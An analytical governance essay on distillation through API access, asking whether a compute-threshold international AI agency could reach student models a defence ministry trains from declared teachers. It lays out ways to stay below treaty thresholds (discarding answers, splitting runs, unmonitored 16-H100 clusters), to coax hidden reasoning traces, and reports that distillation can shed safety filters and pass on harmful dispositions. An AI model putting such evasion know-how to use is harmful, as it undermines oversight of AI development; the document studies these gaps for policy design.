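# Distillation through API access and the reach of an international AI agency over derivative models

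## What is a declared model, and why might a distilled model fall outside the rules?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own products. It also creates a difficulty for some proposals to give an international agency authority over AI models whose training took more than an agreed amount of computation, and potentially over models made from them. A student can acquire a good part of a large teacher's ability with far less computation, and its developer never needs a copy of the teacher. It is unclear whether the agency could claim any authority over a student that a state built this way for its armed forces.

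### An agency triggered by computation

Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, which are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases a draft treaty on two such thresholds. Training above the higher threshold would be illegal. Between the two, a state would report each training run to an international technical body before the run began and give the body's staff access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and could test the result. Below the lower threshold, states and companies could train models without oversight.

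A declared model is one that its state has reported to the international body because its training crossed the agreed threshold. "Covered model" means the same thing.

Other proposals share the general design. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an independent assessor review large training runs before they start, while smaller runs would need no notice. An International AI Agency, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would develop common standards and carry out inspections. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would require the custodians of AI hardware to report their computation to both national agencies and an international one, which could lower the legal limit as algorithms improved.

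Advocates of limits on computation admit that it is a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Developers can estimate computation in advance, and inspectors can count the chips, which are expensive, specialised and needed in large numbers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives another reason to focus on training. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so controlling its use once it exists is much harder than preventing its training.

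This trigger applies whether the purpose is military or civilian. The draft treaty would bind each state as well as its companies. The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the article on training has no exemption for armed forces. Military data centres would have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access, but the body would still have to satisfy itself that no prohibited training was going on there.

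Existing law tends to exempt military AI. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exclusions across its sample. The argument for applying rules regardless of purpose is mostly practical. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that armed forces increasingly rely on publicly available models and cloud computing. The same model can serve a hospital and a military headquarters, and a state that wanted to escape oversight by a civilian-only agency could move its project into the defence budget.

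No such agency exists, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty is missing. The first dedicated meeting of all United Nations members on AI governance took place only in July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). That September, the leaders or ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to set up a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent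 oversight of AI risks* (2026).

There may never be a single agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the particle-physics laboratory CERN, and notes that there could be several overlapping institutions instead. Distilled models would be a problem for any institution that used computation to decide when its rules apply.

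### Copies and students

A trained model is in practice a large file of numbers called weights. Whoever has the file can run the model, alter it and copy it. Barnett puts the size of the top openly published models' weights at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Other developers keep their weights private and sell access through an API, or application programming interface. The customer's software sends requests to a model on the company's servers and receives answers, but the customer never sees the weights.

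A derivative model is a model made from another model. Several common ways of making one carry the weights over:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new material, so that its weights shift somewhat.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one set.
- Compression stores the weights less precisely, or removes some of them, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

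In all of these the new file descends from the old one, and a rule about modified copies would fit them without much strain.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, says that distillation commonly means prompting one model, the teacher, for outputs that are then used to train another, the student. The developer can start with a base model, which is an already trained model, often with published weights, and train it further on the teacher's answers. The student then gets its weights from the base model and some of its behaviour from the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) identifies the attraction as strong performance without the computing power needed to train a model from scratch.

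*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) sets out the standard aim mathematically. For a developer with *n* questions to put to the teacher, it amounts to this:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(T(q_i),\, S_w(q_i)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *q* is a question, numbered from 1 to *n*, *T(q)* is the teacher's output, and *S(q)* is the output of a student with weights *w*. The function *d* measures how far apart the two outputs are. The developer looks for weights *w* that bring the average gap down to a small number *ε*. The formula uses the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so a paying customer's access can be enough to distill the model.

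It is debatable whether such a student should be treated the same as a copy. Toner stresses that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model and can build on it, while distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of its own work. On that view, a student is less than a full copy of its teacher and may be less of a concern.

*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* argues on theoretical grounds that a student may recover a teacher's useful abilities without the controls on them, especially where the teacher's safety depends on filters outside the model. There is also experimental evidence of a related problem. For *Imprinting* (2026), researchers deliberately built teachers with a disposition to accept harm, then distilled them. The disposition could pass to students through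 data that contained no harmful requests or refusals, so an inspector searching the training data for dangerous material could have missed the problem. Testing a declared teacher would also not show how a student behaves after someone else trains it further.

### A ministry and a declared model

Suppose a company has trained a large model, its state has declared it, and the inspectors have approved it. A defence ministry buys API access, perhaps through a contractor. It sends the model many questions about logistics, intelligence analysis and software, and saves the answers. It then trains a small base model with published weights on those answers and installs the result on its own closed network.

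No weights have left the company. The ministry has carried out a training run under the definition that Scher and colleagues use, which covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning. But if the run stayed below the lower threshold, the ministry did not have to report it to the agency. The agency may therefore never learn that the student model exists, even though it has authority over the teacher.

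This plan could fail if some state had declared the base model. The ministry's model would then be a modified copy of a covered model, and the agency might claim authority over it on that ground without mentioning the teacher. A careful ministry would choose a base model that nobody had to declare. It might also use one published before the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could feasibly stop people from using weights already released, though they think states could prevent large modifications.

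### Rule, detection and proof

To claim the ministry's model, the agency would need a rule that covers it, knowledge that it exists, and proof of where it came from.

The rule would have to cover models that inherit only behaviour. The word "derivative" is too ambiguous to ensure this, since a lawyer could read it to mean only models with modified weights. Drafters might hesitate to write a broader rule because academics distil commercial models for research and companies distil their own, so covering every student model of every declared model could include a lot of harmless work. The drafters would need some way to distinguish a military assistant built on a vast number of answers from a university project built on a few hundred.

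A student model is hard to detect because training it may not require a large data centre, and outsiders cannot query it if it runs on a closed network. Barnett warns that states unwilling to admit inspectors to military data centres may be equally unwilling to open classified AI research programmes. The agency might detect distillation more easily through the teacher model's owner, who can keep records of who queried the model and what they asked.

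Unreported distillation would also be hard to prove. If the ministry had reported its run under the draft treaty, the agency's staff could have inspected its training data, including the teacher's answers. Without a report, inspectors who found the model would have a file whose weights descend from the base model. To show that the model was distilled from the teacher, they would have to rely on its behaviour, or on documents and witnesses, while the ministry denied everything.

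Meeting one of these needs does not meet the others. A whistleblower could reveal both the model and its origin, but the agency would still have no claim if its rule covered only copied weights. A broader rule would help little if nobody had found the model.

The need for proof depends on how the drafters write the rule. If the agency's authority extended to any finished model above some tested level of ability, inspectors would not have to prove that the model was distilled from another. Scher and colleagues used computation instead of ability because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, but this matters less once the model exists and inspectors can test it. However, the agency would be much more intrusive, because it would have a reason to examine small models everywhere, including those on military networks.

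### Foreign and domestic teachers

The ministry's position depends heavily on whose model it is querying. In the foreign case, a state distils another country's model in breach of the developer's terms of use. This is unauthorised distillation, which American agencies call "adversarial" or "malicious". Toner told the senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such use by Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, and had judged it a breach of contract. Those reports concern companies rather than ministries, but the teacher's owner would have the same incentive to identify a ministry. The owner also controls the accounts and can keep the logs. An agency could therefore get evidence from a willing owner, although the student model would be in a state that might not have joined the treaty.

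In the domestic case, a state uses a model made in its own country, with the maker's help. This is technically routine. Toner notes that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. A company could do the same for its country's defence ministry. It could lift any usage limits, waive any terms of service, and give the ministry more than API customers see.

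The agency would have some advantages here. The same state would have declared the teacher and held the student, so it would already have accepted obligations. Under the draft treaty, the agency could also have asked for a copy of the teacher to compare with any suspect model. But the agency could not rely on the company to complain, because the company would have helped to build the student and might be under orders to keep it secret.

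## How does a model learn from another model's answers, and how much does it gain?

The ministry in the earlier example would spend most of its effort collecting good data. It would then train its model with ordinary fine-tuning, which developers also use with answers written by people.

### From questions to a trained student

The developer starts with questions about whatever the student is supposed to learn. These can come from exam problems, customer requests and technical documents, and if there are too few, a model can write more. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, took ten factual questions with their answers, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it write 6,000 similar ones. Developers can also use tasks instead of questions. To build a small model that could operate websites, Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation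 of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro invent 250 users, explore six test sites on behalf of each, and write 3,000 tasks.

The teacher then does the tasks, and the developer saves the results. Ideally these include the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer. Companies may hide the trace, as OpenAI did with its o1 models, released in 2024, which returned only a summary. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to get around this by prompting the smaller o1-mini to expand its summary into fuller working.

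Developers can filter a teacher model's answers before training a student on them, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher typically gives. When DeepSeek built a training set with its own reasoning model, R1, it sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It also discarded reasoning traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. A program can check a numerical answer or run code against tests, and another model can judge answers to looser tasks. Lù and Reddy used Gemini as the judge too, and 2,322 of the 3,000 attempts passed.

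The last step is training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The developer shows the base model a question with the teacher's answer and adjusts the weights to make each of the teacher's tokens more probable. After enough examples, the student writes answers of the same kind on its own.

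### Full probabilities and plain text

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the best-known early version of distillation in 2015. Toner notes that they designed it for image and speech recognition. Their student learned from the teacher's whole list of probabilities, which contains more information than its answers alone. For example, a teacher language model continuing the phrase "The ship left the" might give "harbour" 60%, "port" 30% and "dock" 5%. Its text would show only the word it picked, while the probabilities would also show that "port" was a good alternative.

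Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss for this method, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small. For a single token it is

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\tau^2 \sum_{a} p_T^{\tau}(a)\,\log p_S^{\tau}(a), \qquad p^{\tau}(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary, where *p_T* is the probability the teacher gives the token and *p_S* is the probability the student gives it. Each model first computes a raw score *z* for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities using a number *τ*, called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens count for more.

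A customer who sees only text has just one token *y* from the teacher at each step. The loss shrinks to

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p_S(y)$$

The first formula reduces to this one when *τ* is 1 and *y* has a probability of 100%. *SODA* (2026) describes this fine-tuning as the dominant approach for models such as GPT-5 and Claude, with the loss counted only on the answer, not the question.

The two losses are closely related. If a developer could repeatedly sample the teacher's next token at the same point, each token would come up in proportion to its probability, and the average text loss would equal the full loss at a temperature of 1. The developer can therefore get the same information from text, but needs more queries to do so. A company helping its own country's ministry could avoid those extra queries by handing over the probabilities.

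### Learning from the student's own attempts

A teacher model can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a question, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek needed scores for questions with no single right answer, so it had an earlier model, V3, compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and used 66,000 such pairs to train a separate scoring model. A foreign developer could buy the same kind of judgement through an API. Hiding the reasoning trace would not prevent this, because the developer needs only the verdict, which can be a single letter.

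On-policy distillation combines grading with imitation. Plain imitation has a weakness: the student practises only on text that the teacher wrote. In use, one early mistake can take it somewhere its training data never went. In the on-policy version the student writes its own answer and the teacher scores that. A common form of the loss is

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\big[\log p_S(y) - \log p_T(y)\big]$$

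where *y* is now a whole answer drawn from the student. The loss is large when the student readily writes things that the teacher would be unlikely to write.

To compute it, the developer needs the teacher's probability for text that the student wrote, which a text-only API does not return. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that looked to the discriminator like the teacher's. With 200,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat, a student with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) went from 50.0 to 52.1 on a test of general chat. Plain imitation raised its score to 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7.

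This is weak evidence that the student caught up with GPT-5-Chat, because it was already within two points before any distillation and the test barely separated the models. A set of instructions unlike the training data was more informative. On those, plain imitation lowered the same student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while the on-policy method raised it to 50.4.

### What students have gained

The most cited results come from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned several open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 804,745 examples. About half the examples were mathematics and a quarter were code, and the average example was more than 5,000 tokens long. DeepSeek trained these models only to imitate the examples, without reinforcement learning. The table gives Guo and colleagues' figures for the percentage of questions that some of the models answered correctly on the first attempt.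 AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
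| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Newer models have long overtaken all of these, but the comparisons between rows are still useful. The largest Qwen student scored about nine tenths as high as its teacher. It also did much better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The smallest student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did much worse on science and programming. DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its full reasoning traces, so the experiment resembles distillation with the maker's help more than covert distillation through an API.

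In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong studied distillation from a foreign teacher whose reasoning was hidden. In one of two experiments, they fine-tuned a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, on tens of thousands of examples distilled from o1. It solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The paper's title highlights the win over o1-preview, but the margin was one problem, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that the teacher was o1-mini, which stayed well ahead.

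The other experiment used far less data. The team took about 5,000 of the distilled answers, all to mathematics problems, and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. They fine-tuned a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages. Three experts then graded the model's answers to 100 open-ended questions, mostly about planning. The average score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. But the model's accuracy fell on three sets of factual questions, in one case from 69.1% to 62.7%, partly because it had started to simulate using a search engine and make up the results.

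Lù and Reddy provide a more recent case, with the commercial model Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher. Their student, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, went from 31.0% to 41.5% on new tasks of the kind it had trained on, while the teacher scored 51.2%. On a business platform absent from the training data, the student improved from 33.3% to 51.5%, so it had learned more than the layout of the six websites it had trained on. On longer tasks on that platform, it reached only 9.7%, up from 2.2%, while the teacher scored 41.6%.

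### Style, then reasoning

Researchers were once much more doubtful that a model could gain much from another model's answers. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the student models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of knowledge and programming, the students did almost no better than their base models, and more data did not help. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but often got the facts wrong. The researchers concluded that imitation was a "false promise" and that developers should build better base models.

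The same paper also reports a less often quoted result, that imitation worked fairly well for one type of question even though it failed as a way to copy everything ChatGPT could do. When the team trained a student only on the 6,000 factual questions that ChatGPT had written for them, its accuracy on that type of question improved sharply and came close to ChatGPT's.

One later change was in the training material. A bare answer to a mathematics problem contains little that a student model could apply to the next problem, but a reasoning trace shows how to break a problem down, check a step and back out of a mistake. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) trained the same student on 10,000 answers with and without the working. The student scored 67.8% on 500 mathematics problems when trained with the working and 31.4% when trained without it. Some of that drop probably came from teaching the student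 to answer without working anything out, rather than from knowledge it had missed. Programming scores did not fall, presumably because a finished program already shows most of the reasoning behind it.

The Qwen base models that DeepSeek and the Shanghai team started from were also far stronger than the 2023 ones, and a good trace may bring out abilities that a base model already has. None of these experiments cleanly separates the two explanations. The distinction matters little to a ministry, since capable base models are free to download.

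### More data and stronger teachers

How much data a student needs depends on the task. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) increased a mathematics training set from 16,500 to 88,900 examples. One student improved from 71.8% to 79.7% and another from 77.9% to 80.6%. Nearly all of the gain came early, and the last two increases in data each added half a point or less. In chemistry, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) found no such plateau. Going from 50,000 to 360,000 examples raised the score on the target task from 19.3 to 32.5, with a modest loss on unrelated subjects. One possible reason for this difference is that the base models had already seen plenty of school mathematics but much less specialised chemistry.

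Busbridge and colleagues looked for general laws of distillation by training students of up to 12.6 billion parameters on the teacher's full probabilities from the start. They found that if a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to some amount of computation, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that point ordinary training catches up, and with enough data and computation distillation has no advantage. These laws do not transfer directly to a developer who fine-tunes a finished base model on text, but they suggest that distillation is mainly a way to save resources. The next section covers whether the saving is enough to keep a student below a compute threshold.

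They also confirmed the capacity gap, a known oddity in which a better teacher can, past a certain point, produce a worse student. Text-only experiments show something similar. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion, and DeepSeek-R1 was frequently a poor match for a student with only 3 billion. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a test for such mismatches, which gives the student the first part of a correct solution and measures how often the student can finish it. If the student rarely can, the solution is probably too advanced to learn from.

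The largest models are the most likely to be declared, but they are not always the best teachers for a small student. A ministry might do just as well with a mid-sized open model that nobody had to report. An agency whose authority starts with declared models would then have no covered teacher on which to base a claim over the student.

### How much of China's progress is distillation?

Distillation of American models is common in China, including in ordinary civilian work. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026). Besides the Shanghai study, the article describes Alibaba researchers who used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Another team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery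 company Meituan, had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive query and reuse the answer many times. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models.

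People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that distillation is unlikely to be even the main reason they can keep up.

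The size of the gap between American and Chinese models does not show how much Chinese models have gained from distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, tracks the gap on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP criticizes Chinese distillation, but it cautions that the convergence does not establish its cause, and that benchmarks cannot separate the progress Chinese labs made themselves from what they gained through distillation.

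Measuring how much distillation contributed would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. DeepSeek's own experiments offer some indirect evidence, which is mixed. An early version of R1 raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% through reinforcement learning alone, with automatic checks on its answers and no teacher's traces to copy. That fits the view that Chinese engineering accounts for much of the models' performance, although OpenAI's outputs could have reached the underlying base model by another route. With the 32-billion-parameter model, however, distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning. Distillation may well explain more about China's many small models than about its few largest ones.

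For a rule on derivative models, how much distillation contributed to a country's best models matters less than it seems, because a ministry's student model could be useful to it even if that contribution was very small.

### What the student does not inherit

A student model lacks much of its teacher's breadth because it learns from only a sample of the teacher's behaviour, and anything the sample leaves out has to come from the base model. The clearest gap is in factual knowledge, both in the Shanghai study and in 2023. Lù and Reddy's results suggest that students are also weak at long tasks with many dependent steps.

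Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards when nobody intends it to. Huang and colleagues gave their model 600 safety questions before and after fine-tuning, and the share of safe answers fell from 94.3% to 93.0%. On one of the three sets of questions, it fell from 92.0% to 86.5%. The decline is small, but the training data were mathematics problems. A developer who wanted a model that complies with unsafe requests could choose data for that purpose.

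Losing a filter that sits outside the model can matter far more. Guo and colleagues tested R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter, using prompts designed to trick it into giving harmful answers. The filter reduced the share of unsafe responses from 85.9% to 4.3%. These figures are for the teacher, but a student running on a ministry's own computers would have no filter unless the ministry added one. The company's staff can watch for misuse of the hosted model and close accounts, but they couldn't do this for the student.

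A developer can't train on answers the teacher model refuses to give. If the model won't discuss a weapon, the ministry would have to break its questions into harmless-looking parts, or distil general skills and supply the sensitive material itself.

For many military purposes, the loss of breadth may not matter. A model that sorts intelligence reports or drafts supply orders needs no knowledge of poetry or tax law. Such tasks also suit distillation because the ministry knows in advance what kinds of questions the model will face and has staff who can check the answers. Reuters has found Chinese military researchers training models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A general planning assistant would be harder to distill because it would have to handle long chains of decisions in situations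 that nobody had thought to ask the teacher model about.

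## Would a compute threshold catch the student?

A ministry could probably distil a useful model without crossing the compute threshold in any of the main proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest, with monitoring above 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) puts the ban at 10²⁵. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would start licensing at 10²⁵ and ban training only above 10²⁷. A student small enough to go unmonitored under the draft treaty would use no more than a thousandth of the compute needed to reach any threshold in the other three plans, so the treaty's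 limits are the hardest for the ministry to stay under.

### The limits in the draft treaty

Distillation counts as a training run under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues call a run post-training if it comes after pre-training, the first large run, in which a model learns general patterns from huge datasets. They also count any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. The ministry would probably start from a pre-treaty model, so it would face the stricter ban on post-training.

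| Size of the run | What the draft treaty would require |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Advance report, monitoring and inspectors' approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | The same for pre-training; a ban on post-training |
| Above 10²⁴ | A ban on all training, apart from any exceptions for safe uses |

The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia's AI chips, would have to sit in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor, while smaller ones could stay where they were. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. They give no time for 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for the post-training ban, but on the same assumptions it would take 73 days. A ministry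 willing to wait that long could therefore break the ban using chips that nobody was monitoring.

Some real projects are large enough to fall under the post-training ban. *Thomson* (2026) describes two models that developers made by continuing to train existing ones, using about 1.6 × 10²³ and 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Both projects would be over the limit if each counted as a single run. But an earlier stage, which the developers call value re-alignment, took only 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one model and 5.1 × 10²⁰ for another. Even the larger figure is about a twentieth of the monitoring threshold, so a developer can try to change a model's values without using enough compute to trigger monitoring.

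### What the draft leaves out

Scher and colleagues don't mention distillation in their draft's articles or commentary. They come closest in a definition of "methods used to create frontier models", which lists "data generation" next to data curation and training algorithms, but none of the operative articles uses that phrase.

The technical body would keep a whitelist of approved training techniques and could leave distillation off it, but the whitelist would only apply to runs above 10²² FLOP.

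The research restrictions probably would not cover a ministry that fine-tuned a model to draft supply orders. They apply to work that would dramatically reduce the computation needed for systems approaching superintelligence, and to training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". A lawyer might argue that distillation is such a method, but the restrictions are on research, and the ministry would be using a well-known technique that companies use every day to cut costs. The same article also permits and encourages research on specific applications. The restrictions might cover a team that invented a much more efficient way to distil general reasoning.

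Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes on chip production that treaty members could bar non-members from using AI models through APIs. This could cut off a ministry in a country that had refused to join, at least until it found an intermediary, but it would not restrict a ministry in a member state.

The reporting rules also leave a gap on the teacher's side, because states would have to report training runs before they began but would not have to declare models that were already finished. Between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. Since the treaty would ban new training on that scale, the strongest teachers would probably be older models that no state had declared. A rule covering students of declared models would miss the students of these older models unless the treaty also required states to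 register existing models.

### Two runs in numbers

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes a well-established way to estimate training computation from the size of the model and the amount of text. The usual formula is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is there because a model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights.

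The first example is a modest project, on roughly the scale of DeepSeek's distillation experiments. It assumes a student with 32 billion parameters and 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, with two passes through the data:

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (800{,}000 \times 5{,}000 \times 2) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{21}$$

This is about a seventh of the monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed would finish in just under three days. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost the ministry a little over $3,000. The answers would cost about $40,000 if the teacher's owner charged $10 per million tokens. Both prices are assumptions, but even if they were several times too low, a defence ministry could easily afford the project.

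The second example is much larger. It assumes 16 million exchanges of 4,000 tokens each, a number whose origin a later section explains, and a single pass through them. The student has 32 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token, since many large models use only part of themselves at a time:

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (16{,}000{,}000 \times 4{,}000) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{22}$$

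The larger run is above the monitoring threshold but far below the ban. The ministry would have to report it in advance and the inspectors could refuse to approve it, so they would have real oversight if the ministry complied.

However, the run is only about a fifth over the threshold, and the ministry could get below it by using only 13 million of the exchanges. It might do this without meaning to evade the threshold, because developers often throw out bad answers. Lù and Reddy kept 77% of their teacher's attempts, and the same rate here would bring the run down to about 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The ministry might also split the training into two runs. Scher and colleagues apply their limits to each run and don't say whether successive runs on the same model are added together. They do count some kinds of staged training as a single run, so the technical body could argue that the ministry was cheating.

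If the ministry didn't report the larger run, 16 H100s could finish it in about 22 days. Memory might be more of an obstacle than speed. The draft limits unmonitored clusters to the memory of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. By a common rule of thumb, full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 32 billion total parameters would need about 512 gigabytes and would fit. A model with more than about 80 billion total parameters would not fit, even if only 32 billion were active. Some fine-tuning methods need much less memory, however.

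Neither calculation includes the base model's training, which used far more compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible figure, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is over 1,200 times the smaller run and more than the treaty would allow for a new model. But the ministry can use an existing model. For example, OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues.

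### Counting the teacher's work

One way to repair the threshold is to count more of the computation that went into the student. European law already does some of this, although it exempts military models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that recital 111 of the Act, which helps explain its rules, counts "synthetic data generation" toward the total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines also count it, according to PPC Land's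 *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* likewise divides the compute used in distillation between the teacher's generation of data and the student's training, and notes that the teacher's share can be much larger. But counting that share would probably not change the outcome for either run here. A model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token. If the teacher used 200 billion parameters per token, writing the answers would add 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to the smaller run, leaving it well below the monitoring threshold. That run would cross the threshold only if the teacher were more than five times as large or the ministry discarded at least four of every five answers. The larger run is monitored anyway, and with the same teacher it would stay below the threshold for the ban.

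There would also be practical problems. A foreign ministry usually wouldn't know how large the teacher was. The teacher's owner would, but might not know which answers had become training data.

The agency could instead count the computation used to train the teacher. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as doing this for distilled variants of larger models, so that a smaller model still counts as general-purpose if the model it came from did. But "variants" suggests a family of models from one developer, so it is unclear whether the rule would reach a student that an unrelated developer had trained on purchased answers.

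Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that when regulators calculate the computation behind a distilled model, they allow for distillation having reduced it by a factor of up to about ten. The table shows how these rules would treat the two runs under the draft treaty's limits. It applies the factor of ten to the fine-tuning alone, which is stricter on a small student than ignoring distillation but much more lenient than also counting the base model.

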